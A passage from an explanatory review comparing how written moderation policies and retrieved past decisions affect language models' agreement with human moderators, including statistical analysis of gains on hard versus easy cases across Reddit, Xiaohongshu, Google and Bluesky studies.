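| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

Under the original policy, Class-RAG scored only two points higher than a model trained on past decisions without retrieval. Retrieved examples may add little once a model has learned from training how the moderators decide. CaseLaw's lead was much larger after the policy change because the researchers updated its library with the correct new labels. A platform would first have to find the affected cases and have moderators relabel them. If the changes are evenly spread, a library of 40,000 cases would have about 8,000 to relabel.

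CaseLaw's success depends more on condensing posts and having a large library of past cases than on voting. Before comparing a post with past cases, CaseLaw condenses it using a model that the researchers trained on 100,000 annotated posts. In a smaller test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, average recall was about 67% when voting used the raw posts and about 87% when it used the condensed versions. Library size mattered almost as much, with macro-F1 falling from 83.8% to 64.0% when the library had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000. A small community could not expect to match Xiaohongshu's results by copying only the voting rule.

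Meta tested Class-RAG on requests to image generators rather than users' posts and found that the choice of library can matter a lot. On one outside dataset, adding examples from that dataset to the library raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.229 to 0.791. The safe texts in that dataset were photo captions from a separate collection, so the examples may have taught the model to recognise captions, which is much easier than recognising harmless requests.

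### Why the gains differ so much

The table below covers tests that compare a written policy with retrieved examples that the model was not required to follow. It also shows the share of the original errors that disappeared, because a model that already agrees with moderators 98% of the time can gain at most 2 percentage points.

| Test | Written policy only | With retrieved examples | Gain in points | Errors removed |
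|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, election misinformation | 98.3% | 98.2% | −0.1 | None |
| Google, hate speech | 90.1% | 91.1% | +1.0 | 10% |
| Google, harassment | 87.2% | 90.1% | +2.9 | 23% |
| Google, violent extremism | 88.1% | 91.1% | +3.0 | 25% |
| Jev, Reddit forums of all sizes | 48.4% | 53.6% | +5.2 | 10% |
| Jev, six large forums | 52.7% | 65.1% | +12.4 | 26% |
| Xiaohongshu, original policy | 49.8% | 64.9% | +15.1 | 30% |
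| Jev, Facebook's rules | 29.4% | 51.6% | +22.2 | 31% |

The last column is only a rough guide because the scores measure different things, but the results look much more alike there than they do in points. Google's three-point gain on extremism and Jev's 12-point gain in the large forums each removed about a quarter of the errors. Case Law Grounding's 33-point gain is probably also partly due to low starting accuracy. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, GPT-4 Turbo must have been right on at most 67% of the r/Games comments when it had only the rules.

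How often a model agrees with moderators before it sees any examples depends partly on how good the written policy is. Chen and Zhang used the forums' published guidelines, which leave many local norms unwritten. A better policy text can provide some of the same information as examples. Palla and colleagues found that average accuracy rose as they added facts and examples to the policy descriptions in their prompts. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, the best set of examples did only about as well as Bluesky's full policy, with an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60.

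Wu, Liu and colleagues tested expert-written policy text from the advertising company Taboola. They replaced one section of the policy at a time and had GPT-4o review adverts. For misleading financial claims, F1 was 0.55 with a one-sentence definition, 0.60 with a section that their program had drafted from the web, and 0.83 with the section that Taboola's experts had written. This category relies on the company's own compliance wording, which a web search can't find. The researchers did not test examples on the adverts, so it is unknown whether past decisions could have replaced the experts' text.

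Examples should help most where a rule is local to a forum. In the Reddit tests across forums of all sizes, precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 3.1 points on civility rules, which are much the same everywhere, and by 9.3 points on rules that fitted none of the common categories. But the software also has to find a relevant case. The retrieved precedents included the right rule 63% of the time for these unusual rules, but only 8% of the time for rules about location. Jev gained two points on the location rules, though that result comes from only 25 pairs of comments.

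The gain also depends on who supplied the reference labels. At Google and Xiaohongshu, the same group of people labelled both the examples and the test cases. A model could therefore learn from the examples how strict the moderators were and which mistakes they tended to make, and score higher by copying them. In the toxicity tests, the reference label was one group's average rating, and no written rule could fully specify that average. Copying the examples was less useful in the Bluesky study, because they showed the platform's past decisions, while the researchers supplied the reference labels.

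Higher agreement with moderators is therefore not always better moderation. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 400 comments on which the larger model, with retrieved examples, still disagreed with Google's moderators. On hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the moderators in 43%, and the rest lacked the context to decide. On violent extremism, they sided with the moderators in 50% of cases and with the model in 34%. The researchers were not trained moderators, so their verdicts are uncertain too. But if those verdicts are roughly right, a model that learned to match the moderators on all of those hate speech comments would make more mistakes than before.

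## Whether examples help on hard cases or mainly on easy ones

No published study appears to have measured the effect of examples on a model's agreement with trained moderators separately for borderline and clear cases. The closest test, on posts from Bluesky, found that examples did not consistently help more with either kind of case. Indirect evidence from other studies slightly favors larger gains on easy cases.

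If examples help mainly on hard cases, a platform could save money by adding them only when a post looks hard. If they help mainly on easy cases, a rise in overall agreement is no reason to stop sending borderline posts to people.

### Comparing the two gains

The quantity to measure is the gain on hard cases minus the gain on easy ones:

*D* = (*h*₁ − *h*₀) − (*e*₁ − *e*₀)

Here *h* is agreement on hard cases, *e* is agreement on easy cases, and the subscript 0 means without examples and 1 means with examples. If *D* is positive, examples help more on hard cases than on easy ones.

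The overall gain does not reveal *D*. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 posts are hard, and examples raise overall agreement by one point, or ten posts:

| Where the ten extra matches fall | Gain on hard cases | Gain on easy cases | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on hard cases | +10 points | 0 | +10 |
| One on a hard case, nine on easy ones | +1 point | +1 point | 0 |
| All on easy cases | 0 | +1.1 points | −1.1 |

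Most studies report only the overall gain from adding examples. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to use the titles of YouTube videos to judge whether the videos were harmful. Adding 12 examples to a prompt with no definitions of harm raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 69% to 79%. The reference label was the majority vote of a subject expert, a group of crowd workers and a language model, so the researchers could have scored unanimous and split votes separately. The expert matched the majority on 91% of videos and the crowd workers on 61%. Only one of the three voters can be in the minority on any video, so if both figures cover the same videos, at least about 48% of the votes were split.

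Researchers have to decide which cases are hard before they see the results. If they call a case hard because the model got it wrong without examples, luck alone will make examples seem to help on hard cases. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 posts, and adding examples fixes 30 of its errors but breaks 30 of its correct decisions. Overall agreement stays the same, but the "hard" posts show a gain of 30 points and the "easy" ones a loss of 3.3 points.

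Using disagreement between moderators to identify hard cases avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model, and the Reddit decisions in *The Gray Area* would be a ready source of disputed cases. Researchers can also use the errors of other models. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers requests to AI systems in specialised fields, classes a text as hard if at least three of four models misjudge it. This works if the model being tested is not one of the four, but texts with wrong reference labels will also tend to end up in the hard group.

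### Allowing for headroom

A model that already agrees with moderators on nearly all easy cases has little room to improve on them, so comparing gains in percentage points tends to make examples look more helpful on hard cases.

One remedy is to compare the share of errors that examples remove. If agreement rises from 97% to 98.5% on easy cases and from 60% to 65% on hard ones, *D* is +3.5 points, but the examples have removed half of the errors on easy cases and only an eighth of those on hard cases. Points are more useful for estimating how many users will get a different outcome, while the share of errors removed is a better measure of how much of the model's difficulty the examples resolved.

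The share of errors removed is also a biased measure, because it is calculated as if a model could reach 100% agreement. As shown earlier, even a perfect model may match a single moderator on only 60% of borderline posts. A rise from 55% to 58% would then remove 7% of the model's disagreements with the moderator, but 60% of those a perfect model could avoid. Using a panel's decisions as the reference labels reduces this problem.

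### How many hard cases a test needs

Even a large benchmark may contain too few hard cases to detect whether examples help on them. Suppose examples correct the model's decision on 8% of hard cases and introduce errors on 5%, a net gain of three percentage points. With 500 hard cases, that is 40 corrections and 25 new errors, and McNemar's test gives a χ² of 15² / 65, or 3.5, and a *p*-value of about 0.06. With 1,000 hard cases, the same rates give a χ² of 30² / 130, or 6.9, and a *p*-value below 0.01.

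Real samples would vary around those numbers. If examples had this effect, a test with 500 hard cases would fail to reach significance slightly more than half the time, and one with 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. The *ExpGuard* test set has 327 hard requests.

Estimating *D* takes even more cases, because the gain on easy cases is also uncertain. If examples fix 2% of easy cases and break 1%, *D* is two points. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the 95% margin of error would be about ±2.5 points, so the result would be compatible with no difference. Researchers would need about 3,100 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the two groups' *p*-values doesn't show whether the gains differ, because one gain can be significant and the other not, even when they are the same size.

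The test also has to compare right and wrong answers. Bonagiri and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether two set-ups made different decisions on the same videos, but they note that this does not show which set-up is more accurate. They estimated accuracy gains separately by resampling the test set 1,000 times.

### Four groups of Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues came closest to a test by difficulty in September 2026. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four equal groups:

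| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged to be violations | Posts on which two labellers first disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn from all Bluesky posts | 2.7% | 31 |
| Already moderated | Bluesky had applied one of nine moderation labels | 83.7% | 163 |
| Resembling moderated posts | For each moderated post, the closest match that Bluesky had left unlabelled | 34.6% | 120 |
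| Safe | Posts from verified organisations | 0% | 0 |

The posts that resemble moderated ones are the natural proxy for hard cases because they share words, images or topics with posts that Bluesky acted on, but the researchers judged about two-thirds of them harmless.

The researchers tested two kinds of prompt. One contained the complete policy of about 3,000 words, with a definition of each label, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules for applying the labels. The other kept only the definitions, 242 words in all, and added Bluesky's past decisions as examples. The table compares the complete-policy prompt with the prompt that used typical examples, those closest to the average for each label. Each cell gives the score with the policy, then the score with examples. The percentages in the last column are estimates calculated from precision, recall and the share of violations.

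| Posts | Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gemma 4 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.47 | 97 → 95 |
| Random | Gemini 3.5 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 98 → 98 |
| Random | GPT-5.6 | 0.58 → 0.88 | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.42 | 96 → 94 |
| Resembling moderated | Gemma 4 | 0.88 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 86 → 85 |
| Resembling moderated | Gemini 3.5 | 0.87 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 88 → 88 |
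| Resembling moderated | GPT-5.6 | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.72 → 0.63 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 84 → 79 |
| Already moderated | Gemma 4 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 85 → 84 |
| Already moderated | Gemini 3.5 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 86 → 87 |
| Already moderated | GPT-5.6 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 86 → 85 |

On the posts that resemble moderated ones, examples mostly made Gemma and GPT flag more posts. Gemma caught about 35 more of the 346 violations but wrongly flagged about 40 more permitted posts. Its F1 rose slightly, while its agreement with the researchers fell slightly. GPT caught about 30 more violations and wrongly flagged about 75 more permitted posts. Gemini flagged about as many posts with examples as without them, and did about equally well.

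The same pattern appears on random posts. The large rises in recall there come from a small number of violations, apparently 24 based on the published recall scores, which is slightly fewer than the 27 that a 2.7% share would give. With examples, Gemma caught 22 of them instead of 16, but wrongly flagged about 49 harmless posts instead of 22. No model flagged any of the safe posts with the complete policy, and only GPT flagged any with examples (just under 1%).

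If random posts are the easy cases and posts resembling moderated ones are the hard cases, the sign of *D* depends on the model. GPT's agreement fell by between four and five points on the hard posts and about two on the easy ones, so *D* is negative. Gemma's fell by about one point on the hard posts and two on the easy ones, so *D* is slightly positive. For Gemini, *D* is close to zero.

When examples replaced the detailed policy, GPT's errors rose by about 27% on the hard posts and about 46% on the random ones, where it had made far fewer errors to begin with. In relative terms, the change therefore did more damage on easy posts.

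Gemini's small improvement on already moderated posts may not be real. In the tests with examples, a filter in Google's service blocked 11.4% of these posts before the model could answer, compared with at most 0.7% when the prompt contained policy text. The blocked posts were mostly images with sexual content, nudity or self-harm. If they were left out of the scoring, Gemini's two scores cover different sets of posts.

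### Why the most similar examples did worst

Retrieved examples seemed the most promising for borderline posts, but they were the least useful on random posts. Ten models wrongly flagged an average of 13.6% of harmless posts when given typical examples, 17.2% with randomly chosen examples and 28.7% with retrieved ones. Gemma 3, an older model, flagged 55% of the random posts when given retrieved examples. Gemini again changed little, flagging fewer than 6% with every kind of example.

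Many of the added errors involved the label "rude". The ten models wrongly applied it 523 times with typical examples and 1,247 times with retrieved ones. With retrieval, even a harmless remark was shown alongside 90 similar posts that Bluesky had labelled. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that several models matched superficial words or visual features instead of applying the rule to the new post.

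Almost all random posts are harmless, so this failure mainly shows that retrieved examples can worsen decisions on easy cases. It does not show that they are useless on hard ones. Because typical examples had worked best on random posts, the researchers also used them in the main comparison between groups, although such examples rarely fall near the policy line.

Cost is another reason to use examples selectively. Labelling the whole benchmark with GPT cost $63 using the complete policy, $2,001 using typical examples and $2,553 using retrieved ones. With Gemini, it cost $41, $113 and $494, respectively.

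### Limits of the Bluesky comparison

The examples replaced the detailed policy because the posts and their images took up so much of the prompt. The comparison therefore does not test what happens when a platform adds examples to a detailed policy it already has. The best models scored higher on random posts with either the examples or the policy than with the label definitions alone. Each may supply something the other lacks, or they may largely repeat each other.

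The open models also made more decisions per post in the test with examples. Gemma made one decision when given the complete policy, but three when given examples, one each for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and any of the three could flag the post. If each decision wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless posts and the errors are independent, three decisions will wrongly flag about 4.4%. Some of Gemma's extra flags may therefore come from the extra decisions rather than the examples. However, the researchers describe this setup only for the open models, and GPT also flagged more posts with examples.

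The examples came from Bluesky, but the reference labels came from the researchers, who were not trained moderators, so examples can appear to fail when they bring a model closer to the platform's decisions. Majumdar and colleagues examined the 27 posts labelled by Bluesky that Gemma passed when given the complete policy but flagged when given examples. They agreed with the decision to pass 22 of them, including "Performative horseshit" and "You're going to hell", and so counted those 22 changes as errors. Measured against Bluesky's decisions on whether to act, all 27 changes would have been corrections.

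Human moderators made only some of those decisions. Bluesky's software applies six of the nine labels, and people apply the other three ("rude", "intolerance" and "threat"). About two-thirds of the violation examples therefore came from categories that software handles.

Resemblance to a moderated post is a rough proxy for difficulty. The two labellers initially disagreed on 12% of the posts that resembled moderated ones, but on 16% of the posts that Bluesky had already moderated. By that measure, the already moderated posts were harder for people, even though the models' F1 scores were highest on them. F1 is misleading here because most of those posts were violations, and estimated agreement was about the same in both groups.

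The researchers could have used their own records to make a better split, comparing the gain from examples on the 314 posts that divided the labellers with the gain on the other 3,686. Even then, 314 posts would probably be too few. If examples corrected the model's answers on 8% of them and introduced errors on 5%, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of about 0.14.

The hardest posts may not have labels reliable enough to show whether examples help. When the researchers judged which of two disagreeing models had decided better, their kappa was only 0.27. Where one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision in just 40% of cases. They could also answer "both" or "neither", which made agreement less likely than on a yes-or-no question. Still, if adding examples to the prompt had changed a model's answer on one of these posts, one researcher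 might well have considered the change an improvement and the other an error.

Mazzoni and Failla avoided the mismatch between examples and reference labels by using the researchers' labels for both. With the five most similar posts as precedents, Jev's AUROC on the benchmark rose from 0.89 to 0.94. But this result pools four groups with very different shares of violations. Scoring each post only by its group's share would give an AUROC of about 0.92. Precedents could therefore raise the pooled score just by helping Jev identify the kind of post, such as an announcement from a government body, without improving its decisions on the hard posts within any group.

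### Indirect evidence from other tests

Two other sets of published results can be divided into easier and harder cases, although neither study did so to answer this question. At Xiaohongshu, Lu, Li and colleagues reported recall for each of four risk levels. The two middle levels, low and medium risk, are plausibly harder than safe and high risk because a model can rate them too high or too low. For Reddit, Mazzoni and Failla reported Jev's accuracy on 27 kinds of rule beside that of GPT-5.2, which was also given the surrounding discussion. The table uses GPT-5.2's accuracy as a measure of difficulty that does not depend on Jev, and treats a rule as harder if GPT-5.2 was right less than 56% of the time.

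| Test | Gain on easier cases | Gain on harder cases | Errors removed, easier | Errors removed, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu, four risk levels | +17.4 points | +12.7 points | 37% | 24% |
| Reddit, all kinds of rule | +5.0 points | +3.1 points | 11% | 6% |
| Reddit, without the "other" category | +2.6 points | +3.1 points | 6% | 6% |

The Xiaohongshu result suggests that examples help more on easy cases, but risk level is a doubtful measure of difficulty. Without examples, the model's recall was 53% on medium-risk posts and 51% on high-risk ones, so posts in the middle of the risk scale were not always harder. Examples raised recall by 10 points on medium-risk posts and 17 on high-risk ones. Precision improved more evenly, by an average of about 14 points in the middle of the scale and 16 at the ends.

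The Reddit result depends on the "other" category of unusual rules. Precedents helped Jev a great deal on these rules, which make up a quarter of the test. Without that category, the gains on easier and harder rules differ by half a point, with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points.

Some of these rules are hard because applying them takes information that precedents cannot supply. A rule that allows certain posts only on certain days requires the date, and a rule against reposts requires knowledge of earlier posts. Precedents raised Jev's accuracy by only about one point on reposts and lowered it by about three on day-specific rules, though the second figure comes from just 18 pairs of comments.

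Google's results, by contrast, weakly suggest that examples help more on harder cases. In the tests by Thomas and colleagues, retrieved examples helped the larger model on the three policies where it started at around 90% agreement or below, but not on election misinformation, where it started at 98%. This compares whole policies, and the effect on hard comments within each policy may have been different.

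Classifiers trained on labelled posts can still be much less accurate on posts that annotators disagree about. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that annotators labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Two models, one trained on single labels and the other on labels that preserved the annotators' disagreement, were both more than 22 points less accurate on posts the annotators disagreed about than on posts they agreed about. A model that predicted each annotator's label separately had a gap of 28 points. These results compare accuracy after training rather than the gain from adding examples to a prompt, so they are weak evidence about whether such examples help on hard cases. But they are consistent with the results for Jev, whose AUROC on the offensive and normal posts in the same collection rose by only 0.005 with precedents.

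Whether examples help probably depends more on why a case is hard than on how hard it is. If the written policy leaves out a local norm that moderators apply consistently, past decisions can supply it, which may be why precedents helped so much with Reddit's unusual rules. But if moderators decide similar cases differently, the precedents will conflict. In Chen and Zhang's tests, binding precedents brought a significant gain in every group except r/AmItheAsshole, where moderators seem to tolerate ambiguous comments.
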